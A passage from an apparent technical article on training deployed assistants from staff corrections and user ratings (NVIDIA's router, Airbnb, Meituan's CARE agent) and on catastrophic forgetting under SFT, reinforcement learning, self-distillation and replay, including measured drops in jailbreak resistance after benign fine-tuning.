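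| Model | Helpfulness without live annotations | Helpfulness with them | Citation correctness without | Citation correctness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.373 | 0.636 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.379 | 0.606 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.672 | 0.683 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.105 | 0.122 |

The two small models became much more helpful, while the large ones hardly improved. Zhao and colleagues call the effect on helpfulness at 70B "mixed", and the gain of 0.012 in the table is about as large as the difference between the two runs with the filter. The 70B model's citations did improve. But a 3B model trained on staff annotations scored as high on helpfulness as a 70B model without them, which suggests that such training could make a system cheaper.

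### NVIDIA's 495 complaints

NVIDIA has used its employees' feedback in this way. Its internal assistant has a router, originally Llama 3.1 70B, that sends each question to one of seven "experts", each with its own documents on subjects such as company policy, finance or the cafeteria menu. Another step rephrases the question as search terms. When an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the router sent the question to the expert on public holidays instead of the one on company policies, and the assistant replied that it did not have enough information.

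Shukla and colleagues collected 1,224 ratings in the three months after release, 729 positive and 495 negative. They describe these as thumbs up or down from employees using the assistant. Arunagiri (2025), a member of NVIDIA's staff, says instead in the talk *Effective AI Agents Need Data Flywheels, Not The Next Biggest LLM* that the team circulated a form asking employees to submit a few questions and say whether the answers were useful. Employees who think up questions to fill in a form may ask different things from those who need an answer.

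A complaint doesn't show which component failed, so the team gave the 495 negative cases to an LLM judge. The judge received each question, the router's choice of expert and 17 worked examples, and flagged 140 cases as routing errors. Human experts confirmed only 32. Shukla and colleagues write that the judge detected routing errors accurately "at a rate of 77%", but by their own counts 77% of its flags were wrong. Without the human review, the team would have added 108 false corrections to the training data.

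Even so, the judge saved work, because the experts could start from 140 cases instead of 495. The paper doesn't say whether anyone checked the other 355 for errors the judge had missed.

### A cheaper router

The team combined the 32 corrections with 729 "original" examples and removed duplicates, leaving 685. It used 60% for training and the other 274 for testing.

| Router | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
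| Llama 3.1 70B, no fine-tuning | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuned | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |

Fine-tuning accounts for at most ten points of the 8B model's rise from 14% to 96%, because prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged, raised its score to 86%. The 14% starting point is misleading. According to one of Arunagiri's slides, the team had optimised the prompt for the 70B model, and it may not have suited the 8B one. The smaller 3B model scored 53% with the same prompt.

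The fine-tuned 8B model was no more accurate than the 70B router it replaced. Both scored 96%, but the meaning of that score is doubtful. There were 729 original examples and 729 positive ratings, so the examples are probably the questions whose answers employees liked, labelled with the expert that the old router had chosen. If so, the old router was right on all 729 by definition and wrong on all 32 corrections, which gives an accuracy of 96% however well it handled the rest of the assistant's traffic.

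On that reading, the new router mostly learned to copy the old one. Only about 19 of the corrections would have gone into training and 13 into the test, too few to show whether the new router avoids the old one's mistakes. The test is also too small to support firm conclusions about the 1B and 3B models, because their two-point deficit amounts to only five or six questions.

The savings are better supported. NVIDIA reports that the 8B router runs on one GPU instead of two. Arunagiri claims that a 1B router would cut the cost of running the model by 98%, but does not explain the calculation. Routing time also fell by 70%, but this saves only 0.18 seconds, which an employee would hardly notice because the assistant took about 12 seconds on average to answer a question.

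A company can make savings like these without reviewers. NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* describes a later system that trains small models on a large model's logged answers, with no human labels. In a demonstration with synthetic customer-service questions, a 1B model reached 98% of a 70B model's accuracy at calling the right tools. Because the 70B model's answers served as the standard of correctness, the 1B model could also copy its mistakes. Human reports are valuable mainly because they can reveal such mistakes, and they revealed 32 in the router's case.

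### Five thousand examples from four

The rephrasing step had even fewer corrections to learn from. Someone read 250 of the complaints and found ten bad rephrasings. In one, an employee in the Netherlands asked about pay day, and the assistant searched for pay dates in the United States. Shukla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B four of the ten as examples, along with the company's internal web pages, and had it write about 5,000 new questions with suitable search terms.

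The synthetic data added breadth. The four corrections served as examples of good rephrasing, and the web pages supplied names and abbreviations that employees might use. For example, the old model had expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning", when it stands for "Real Estate & Site Services". But a model generated the questions from documents that contained the answers. Employees who don't know the answer, or even the name of the department, may phrase their questions differently.

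After fine-tuning, an 8B model rephrased 77.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the old 70B model, and the delay fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. The increase in accuracy is the only gain in quality that NVIDIA measured, and it is uncertain. The 500 test questions came from the same synthetic set as the 8B model's 4,000 training examples, which gives that model an advantage. With 500 questions, each score also has a margin of error of almost four points.

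The two updates addressed routing and rephrasing errors. Shukla and colleagues attribute about 5% of the complaints to routing and 3% to rephrasing, so fixing every such error would still leave more than 90% of the complaints. They conclude that retrieval, ranking and answer generation need more work.

NVIDIA tests the whole assistant on a regression set of about 300 questions on benefits, holidays, policies and IT, which staff update regularly. Each question has a correct answer and the sources the assistant should cite, and an LLM judge scores the assistant's answers. Before NVIDIA updated the components, the assistant scored 4.2 out of 5 for correctness. The paper gives no score after the component updates, so it doesn't show whether the better components led to better answers.

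A bad update would affect more than 30,000 employees, so Shukla and colleagues advise monitoring accuracy, delay and user feedback throughout a staged release. They leave preventing catastrophic forgetting to future work. Forgetting is a minor concern for a router that only chooses among seven experts, but it would matter more for the model that writes the answers.

### Who reports an error

The assistant received about 2,000 questions a week, or some 26,000 in three months. If the ratings came from ordinary use, employees rated fewer than one answer in twenty. Let $q$ be the share of answers that satisfied them, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied employee leave a rating. The share of positive ratings is then

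$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

At NVIDIA, 60% of the ratings were positive, but we can't tell from the ratings alone what share of all answers were satisfactory. It was also 60% if satisfied and dissatisfied employees were equally likely to leave a rating, but 82% if dissatisfied employees were three times as likely to leave one.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system where only 34% of the ratings were positive but an estimated 83% of answers were good. By the formula above, this would happen if dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. They also simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of true quality. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates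 quality within each group and weights the groups by their share of all traffic. It reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when they gave it rough figures for how often users leave positive and negative ratings. Without those figures, the error was 22 to 33 points.

Selective reporting affects training as well as measurement, because the training corrections come from the errors people report. The employee who asked about vacation days in Canada could see that the assistant had failed. If it had confidently given the wrong number of days, the employee might have believed it and clicked thumbs up. NVIDIA could then have added the wrong answer to its positive examples.

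Airbnb's pilot was less exposed to this problem because its staff annotated cases as part of their daily work and knew the policies better than most customers do. But four questions per case are a lot to ask of a larger workforce. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing them with short, optional questions, directed to cases where the model is uncertain. Staff would then choose what to report, so Zhao and colleagues also propose weighting each report by one divided by the chance that a case of its kind gets reported. If staff report one in 50 cases of some kind, each of those reports would count 50 times. The method needs a good estimate of that chance and at least some reports of every kind of error.

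## Whether new training erases old abilities

Airbnb mixes older annotations into each round of training, while NVIDIA left catastrophic forgetting to future work. How much protection a model needs depends on what causes forgetting, and researchers disagree about that. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in small neural networks in 1989, and by 2024 several groups had measured it in fine-tuned language models. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that SFT causes forgetting because its target texts come from outside the model. Others reply that most of the reported forgetting came from training too aggressively. Staff corrections come from outside the model, so the shop needs a different training method if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, it can keep SFT and train more gently.

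### How far a model moves

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model. The new tasks were maths problems, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. The SFT models imitated worked answers, which for maths and chemistry came from stronger models. The reinforcement learning models wrote their own answers and got a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. For each method, the team trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as coding, general knowledge and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks and left scores on the unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. With SFT, those scores fell as performance on the new task rose, most sharply when the new task was maths.

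Their explanation rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ. For one input,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old model and $\pi$ the new one. It is zero if they give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model abandons what the old one used to write. Suppose that after "You can" the old model gives "return" a probability of 0.95 and "keep" 0.05. If training raises "keep" to 0.6, the divergence for that word is 0.7. If training raises it to 0.99, the divergence is 4.2. Both versions write "keep" if the shop always uses the likeliest word, so their kettle replies look the same, but one has moved six times as far.

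Reinforcement learning tends to stop at a nearby solution because it can only reinforce replies that the model already writes. Write $p$ for the old model, $S$ for the set of correct replies and $p(S)$ for how often the old model produces one. For any model $q$ that writes only correct replies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the old model with its wrong replies removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The last term is the same for every $q$, so the closest model that is always correct is $p(\cdot \mid S)$ itself. Suppose the old model writes "You can keep the kettle" 4% of the time, "No need to send the kettle back" 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. The closest correct model uses these two replies 80% and 20% of the time, at a distance of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. If staff always send a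 house-style reply that the old model would write once in 10,000 attempts, a model that fully learns to imitate them has to travel $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution, though under conditions that real networks don't fully meet.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to label digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different sets of answers were correct. After further training on the digits alone, the KL divergence on the digits predicted how much the network had forgotten about clothes, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The size of the weight change was a much weaker predictor, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. For the language models, KL fit less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

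The digit task was simple enough for researchers to calculate which correct labels were closest to the old network's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So even on this side's evidence, SFT can retain old abilities if its targets resemble what the model would already have written.

### Training on the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found an even larger gap. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8B parameters on general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and arithmetic puzzles. The answers used for SFT came from Llama 3.3 70B. On general knowledge, SFT raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. On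 instruction following, SFT gained more than reinforcement learning (25.2 points against 18.4) but lost more on other tests (27.8 points against 3.4).

Reinforcement learning's lower forgetting does not generally seem to come from the penalty it often includes for straying from the old model. Removing the penalty changed little, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. A simpler reinforcement learning method learned less but still forgot far less than SFT. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, rather than the penalty, protects the old abilities.

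One of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the targets' distance from the original model matters. They ran SFT on correct answers that the original model had written, which is close to sampling from $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the nearest correct solution. After this training on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tests, more than the 28.9 it lost when it imitated the 70B model. It also ended up far from the original model, with a KL divergence of 39, compared with 4 for reinforcement learning.

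When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), SFT caused little or no forgetting. They infer that the answers have to be updated as the model changes. Another possible explanation is that SFT on fixed answers keeps raising their probability, and large updates can raise it well beyond what the new task needs.

Their simulation with bell curves is consistent with both readings. An SFT-like method lost 12% of its overlap with the old curve while learning the new one, and a method resembling reinforcement learning lost almost none. But the SFT-like method's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 15 times as high. At the lower rate, it didn't reach the new curve in the 1,000 steps allowed.

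### Self-distillation, step by step

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score any answer the model might write, but a company that collects staff corrections has only one good answer per case. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains on-policy from such answers. Meituan uses a form of SDFT for its customer-service agent.

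The model plays two roles. As the student, it receives the customer's message and writes a reply of its own. As the teacher, it receives the same message together with the staff member's correction and an instruction to answer in its own words. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's reply and, at each token, predicts what should come next. Training then moves the student's prediction at that point towards the teacher's. In the form that the team used in practice, the gap between the two predictions at token $t$ is

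$$d_t = \sum_{w} P_t(w) \log \frac{P_t(w)}{Q_t(w)}, \qquad P_t(w) = \pi_{\bar\theta}(w \mid x, y^+, \hat y_{<t}), \quad Q_t(w) = \pi_\theta(w \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

where $\hat y$ is the student's reply, $y^+$ is the correction and $w$ runs over every possible next token. $P_t$ is the teacher's prediction and $Q_t$ the student's, so $d_t$ is the KL divergence between them. The loss adds up $d_t$ over the whole reply and averages the total over the replies that the student writes. The teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the student's. A teacher that never changed held the student back, and one that copied the student at every step made training unstable.

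Suppose the student writes "You can return the kettle". After "You can", the teacher, which was given the correction, assigns "keep" a probability of 0.9, while the student assigns it 0.05. This position adds about 2.4 to the loss, and positions where the two agree add nothing. The teacher also has to continue from the student's mistake. It might give a high probability to "but you don't have to", which shows the student how to recover. SFT on the correction doesn't teach this recovery, because the correction doesn't contain the mistake.

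The method works only if the teacher is good and stays close to the old model. On the tool task, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the right tool for 42% of requests on its own and for all of them when the prompt included the worked answer. The perfect score is unsurprising given that help, but the model's reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases the team read. The teacher's KL divergence from the old model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

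The table gives the results in per cent. Before training, the model averaged 65.5 on the six older benchmarks.

| New task | Score before | SFT, new task | SFT, old benchmarks | SDFT, new task | SDFT, old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Models learned new tasks better and forgot less with SDFT than with SFT. When the team trained one model on all three tasks in turn, the model kept each skill with SDFT, but with SFT it lost much of the previous skill whenever it started the next task.

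Staff corrections usually contain the right reply but not the reasoning behind it, so another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues is especially relevant. They trained Olmo 3 7B Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened the model's reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31% to 24%. SDFT raised accuracy from 31% to 44% because the teacher still reasoned in the model's usual way.

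SDFT also took about four times as long to train as SFT. With a 3B model, which was too weak a teacher, SDFT did worse than SFT. The method also struggled when the model had to fundamentally change how it wrote, for example by learning to reason step by step. All the worked answers came from experts or stronger models, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave training on faulty ones to future work. A shop whose staff sometimes get the £50 rule wrong would need to know how SDFT handles such errors.

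### The same experiments with gentler settings

For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues reported the settings that gave the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues argue that this choice made SFT look much worse than it is. They repeated the tool experiment on the same model and varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used in each update).

With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 64, SFT scored 67.4% on tool use, but its average on the old benchmarks fell from 65.0 to 54.3. With a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, it scored 66.3% on tool use and averaged 63.5 on the old benchmarks. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference in tool use is a single question. Anyone who chose the settings by tool score alone would have given up 9.27 points on the old benchmarks for one more correct answer.

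They then trained a model on chemistry followed by tool use. With the higher learning rate in both stages, the SFT model reached 64% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry ability. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size for the tool stage only, the SFT model learned to use the tools and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the comparisons in *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

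| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

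Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in every row, but SFT still retained less than reinforcement learning in the 1B model. The rerun left out the arithmetic puzzles, where reinforcement learning had its largest lead, because the published SFT answers contained no reasoning.

The original learning rate is uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* gives $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 8B model, but according to Joshi and colleagues, the published training script uses ten times that. Their rerun on instruction following lost 25.9 points at the higher rate, close to the original 27.8, and 1.6 points at the lower rate with smaller batches. The published forgetting therefore probably came from the higher rate.

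Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. With it, SFT caused less forgetting but couldn't match the new-task score, even with ten epochs instead of two. That test used the model's own answers, and their standard batches were 64 or 128 examples. The rerun used batches of 16, which give the model four to eight times as many updates per epoch. That may be why a low rate was enough there.

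The rebuttal is weaker against *RL's Razor*, whose experiments Joshi and colleagues did not rerun. *RL's Razor* included SFT runs with a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, and it compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, not just the best new-task scores. It also reports that SFT on chemistry caused substantial forgetting in 7B and 14B models. On the same chemistry data, Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on old tests, though their set of old tests was somewhat different. They say they had trouble reproducing as much forgetting as the self-distillation paper reports, even when they chose settings by new-task score alone, and they don't know why.

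### Two rules for choosing a version

If the settings matter this much, a trainer needs a rule for choosing among the resulting models. Joshi and colleagues define a learning delta and a retention delta:

$$\Delta_L = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{tuned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{base}), \qquad \Delta_R = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{tuned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{base})$$

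$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the new task. $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}$ is average accuracy over nine categories of older abilities: coding, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

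Their main rule picks the version with the highest sum, $\Delta_L + \Delta_R$. The alternative sets a forgetting budget $\varepsilon$ and picks the version with the highest $\Delta_L$ among those with $-\Delta_R \le \varepsilon$. Suppose the shop has trained three versions of its assistant (the numbers are invented):

| Version | $\Delta_L$, refund replies | $\Delta_R$, old abilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
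| A | +20 | −1 | 19 |
| B | +26 | −4 | 22 |
| C | +28 | −11 | 17 |

If the shop chose by the sum, it would release B. If it accepted a loss of at most 2 points, it would rule out B and C and release A. If it looked only at refund replies, it would release C.

Both rules depend on an average, which can hide a large drop in one ability. B's average loss of 4 points could mean that all nine abilities got slightly worse, or that eight stayed the same and one fell by 36 points. If that one was refusing harmful requests, the shop would probably not want B, however high it scored on refunds.

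Joshi and colleagues compared SFT and SDFT on three tasks with Qwen 2.5 7B. With settings chosen by the sum, the two methods performed similarly on two of the tasks. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, both gained 28.5, while SFT lost 2.8 and SDFT lost 2.1. SDFT was clearly better on questions from the American bar exam, where it gained 26.7 and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When losses were capped at 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT only 7.3. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, though it too could cause catastrophic forgetting at high ones.

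Testing nine abilities for every setting takes a lot of resources, but on all three tasks, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choices as testing all nine. The size of the weight changes and the training loss are easier to check, but neither distinguished the versions that forgot catastrophically.

Tests for forgetting should include writing tasks. At the highest learning rate, scores on written tasks such as coding and instruction following fell by 20 to 49 points, while multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8. A model may still recognise the right answer when it can no longer produce one in a usable form. If a business needs written replies, multiple-choice scores would not show most of the damage.

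### Harmless data can weaken safety behaviour

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when nobody intends it, so Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests in their suite. None of their three training sets is designed to make the model less safe. The table shows the safety scores of the 7B models selected using the sum rule.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | Resisting jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests |
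|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry, SFT | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 13.4 | 73.0 |
| Tool use, SFT | 17.6 | 73.8 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 15.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 10.7 | 65.2 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 11.8 | 70.9 |

Both safety scores fell in all six models, and in all six from the same experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B. SFT on bar exam questions cut the jailbreak score by half or more at both model sizes. A retention-aware rule had picked these versions, so careless tuning does not explain the losses.

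On-policy training (SDFT) did not reliably reduce forgetting. With the same learning rate and batch size, the 7B chemistry model lost 8.1 points of jailbreak resistance under SDFT and 3.6 under SFT. SDFT learned slightly more chemistry, but that seems too little to explain the difference. Across both model sizes, SDFT ended with less jailbreak resistance than SFT in four of six comparisons, with the bar exam as the exception.

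The average can hide this kind of loss. When the 7B model learned chemistry through SFT, its average across the nine categories fell only 1.4 points, partly because its coding score rose by almost 6. But it lost a sixth of its jailbreak score. For a shop, better coding doesn't make up for an assistant that is easier to manipulate, so safety scores need their own limits. It is uncertain how well these results apply to other models. The 7B model resisted jailbreaks poorly even before this training, and another model judged the responses.

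### Replaying old examples

With plain replay, the shop would add some old delivery and warranty cases, with their original answers, to each new batch of refund corrections. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from the model instead. After each task, the latest model answers a sample of old prompts again. A scoring rule picks the best answers, which are added to the data for the next task. Training is ordinary SFT and needs no teacher.

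They trained models on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. To measure forgetting, they used backward transfer:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<N}\left(a_{i,N} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $a_{i,j}$ the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$, so a negative value means that the model got worse at tasks it had already learned. Replay data equal to 1% of the new task's data made a large difference for Qwen 2.5 7B:

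| Method | Backward transfer | Reported final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | −13.9 | 55.0 |
| Plain replay | −4.3 | 62.6 |
| On-policy replay | −2.3 | 65.5 |
| SDFT without replay | −1.0 | 61.2 |

The model trained with SDFT forgot the least, but it barely learned to summarise meetings, scoring 28 compared with 60 for plain replay. This fits SDFT's known difficulty with large changes in how a model writes.

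The quality of the replayed answers mattered as well as their origin. In a test with 10% replay, backward transfer was −1.4 with plain replay and −0.7 with on-policy replay. Replaying the model's worst answers instead of its best lowered it to −3.5, so the shop would need a reliable way to score old answers. One version of the method scores them by the model's own confidence. It worked about as well on average but kept wrong maths answers that the model was confident in. If the shop's model had learned to promise refunds in 3 days, that version could replay the promise in every later round.

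The advantage of on-policy replay over plain replay is uncertain. The reported accuracy is supposed to be the mean of eight task scores, but the plain replay scores average 65.5, not the reported 62.6. The on-policy replay scores average 66.1, so the lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.6. The scores for a second model, Qwen3 8B, also look wrong. For SFT, plain replay and SDFT, they are exactly 0.40 points above those of Qwen 2.5 on at least five of the eight tasks, which is very unlikely in separate experiments. The evidence supports using some form of replay much more strongly than it supports choosing on-policy replay.

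These runs also suggest that settings which are safe for one round of training may not be safe for eight, which matters to a shop that updates its model every month. The model trained with SFT without replay forgot a lot over eight tasks, even though its learning rate was $1 \times 10^{-5}$, the same as in the gentler tool experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because the eight-task training used larger batches and more epochs.

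Replay is harder when the old data is unavailable, as it usually is for a company that starts from someone else's open model. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had Llama 3 70B generate 100,000 plausible user requests. Three models then wrote and graded answers. Training on a mix of 83% this synthetic data and 17% medical questions raised the model's average on general benchmarks from 39.0 to 39.2. Mixes that used public datasets instead gave averages between 35.9 and 38.8. Ding and Wang did not train a model on the medical data alone, and their learning rate was only $1 \times 10^{-6}$, so it's unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent.

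### What would settle the dispute

Both sides find that models with similar new-task scores can differ greatly in what they have forgotten. They also agree that SFT doesn't have to cause catastrophic forgetting, as *RL's Razor* showed using specially chosen digit labels. Neither side claims that on-policy training is completely safe, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss remains with SDFT. *Learning without Overwriting*, a theoretical paper from 2026 that mainly concerns learning several tasks, adds that SFT and self-distillation differ little when a model learns only one.

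The two explanations may be compatible, since a low learning rate could protect old abilities by keeping the KL divergence small. Joshi and colleagues tracked changes in the weights but do not report KL, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. The evidence that KL governs forgetting is also mixed. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, although they pooled tasks with very different typical divergences, which may have obscured the relationship.

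An experiment to separate the explanations would train the same model on the same prompts with outside answers, with the model's own original answers, and with answers it writes during training (on-policy data). Researchers would try the same wide range of learning rates and batch sizes for each kind of data, and record the new-task gain, the KL divergence and the loss of each old ability for every run. If on-policy runs forget less than SFT runs with the same gain, but no less than those with the same KL divergence, on-policy data helps by keeping the model close to the original. If they forget less even at the same divergence, on-policy data has some further benefit. If the best SFT runs forget as little as on-policy runs at every level of gain, the source of the answers matters little once the learning rate and batch size are well chosen. The tasks should include some as demanding as the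 bar exam, where tuning did not close the gap.

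## Five rounds of updates to Meituan's customer-service agent

Meituan used self-distillation to train CARE, its customer-service system, and Jiang and colleagues report the results of five rounds of training between July and October 2026. CARE handles complaints about food deliveries in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. GPT-5.4 originally did this work. Meituan wanted its own model that would be cheaper, faster and easier to control, so it started training Gemma 4 31B, an open model. Both models work as agents, using tools over several steps to look up orders, issue refunds or transfer customers to support staff.

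### A first version trained on GPT-5.4's logs

At the start, the new model had not served any customers, so Meituan had no corrections of its mistakes. Instead, Meituan used SFT to train the model to imitate about 15,000 of the old system's conversations. Before training, a screening model removed conversations with visible mistakes. Another model made some replies warmer by borrowing wording from support staff, without changing the facts or actions.

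The model handled 93.0% of simulated cases correctly, up from 79.0%. But its conversations also contained more confirmed failures, meaning mistakes that Meituan's inspection system found and a separate review upheld. The rate was 6.42%, compared with 5.59% for Gemma before training and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues think the model learned the company's procedures from the logs, but not how to avoid the mistakes that appear only when it acts on its own.

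Gemma's rate may also be lower because it failed a fifth of the simulated cases, and an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to make a mistake. The two rates amount to about 36 and 31 of the 559 test cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Customer ratings are better evidence that the first version was worse than GPT-5.4. Its share of four- and five-star ratings was 4.6 points lower over the same days (p = 0.03).

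### One failed conversation

On 1 August, a customer in Saudi Arabia complained in Arabic that the company had taken payment for an order but never confirmed it. The agent, running the first version of the model, asked which order, and the app suggested a recent one from a different merchant. Jiang and colleagues call the merchant the customer meant Merchant A and the other Merchant B.

The customer replied that the order was from Merchant A. The agent looked up the Merchant B order anyway and reported that it had been delivered and had no refund request. The customer then explained that the order was a new one for desserts from Merchant A. The agent acknowledged this, but the card below its reply still showed the Merchant B order. The customer clicked "confirm" on the card, and the agent passed the case to support staff without checking the right order. Under Meituan's rules, when a customer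 says the current order is wrong, the agent must ask for the new one and must not reuse the earlier result.

An external frontier model inspects such conversations. It receives the dialogue, tool results, order records and rules, but not which model wrote the replies or how they were previously graded. It works out what the customer wanted, what the agent did or promised, and whether that broke a rule, and must tie every conclusion to a specific place in the record. A separate reviewer model then challenges the analysis. In a final check, Meituan excludes from training any case that lacks complete evidence or a single identifiable turn where things went wrong.

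The reviewer confirmed the Merchant A failure at the first attempt, and the whole inspection took 18.5 minutes. Inspecting another refund conversation from the same day took 26 minutes. That customer was also frustrated, received no refund status and saw a card for the wrong merchant. But the order tool had returned nothing, so the rules allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick an order. The reviewer rejected the first analysis and approved a revised one that found no failure. An inspector who judged the agent by the customer's mood might have corrected an agent that was already following the rules.

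### Model error or tool error

In the Merchant A conversation, the agent ignored what the customer wrote, but the tool that identifies the current order also kept returning the wrong order, from Merchant B, even after the customer's correction. Jiang and colleagues do not report whether CARE attributed the error to the agent or the tool.

Where possible, CARE identifies the cause of an error by replaying the conversation and changing only the model, the rules or the tool each time. If the first error came from a tool, the conversation produces no training example, even if the model made mistakes later. If the cause remains unclear, Meituan holds the case back.

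Jiang and colleagues don't report how accurate the attribution is, and other studies suggest that errors could be common. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the step that caused an agent to fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also writes CARE's repairs, found it in 51% of transcripts in a set averaging 9 steps and 25% in a set averaging 29. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 39 failed conversations with simulated retail customers. With only the transcript, GPT-5 had a 30% success rate at finding the mistake from which the agent never recovered. Its success rate rose to 43% when it also received a list of rules and constraints that the agent had apparently broken. At best, it picked the right cause out of nine 47% of the time.

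People did this more consistently. Three annotators independently labelled 30 failed runs from several kinds of agent, with an average kappa of 0.89, where 1 means complete agreement. But a retail case took them about 20 minutes. Meituan's inspector has more evidence than a transcript alone and can decline to decide, so it may be much more accurate than the models in these tests. To find out, the company would need people to check a sample of the inspector's attributions.

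### Repairing a single decision

If the model caused the Merchant A failure, CARE would cut the conversation just before the agent's first wrong decision, which was to go ahead with the Merchant B order after the customer had named Merchant A. The later messages are not useful as training text because a better decision would have led to a different conversation.

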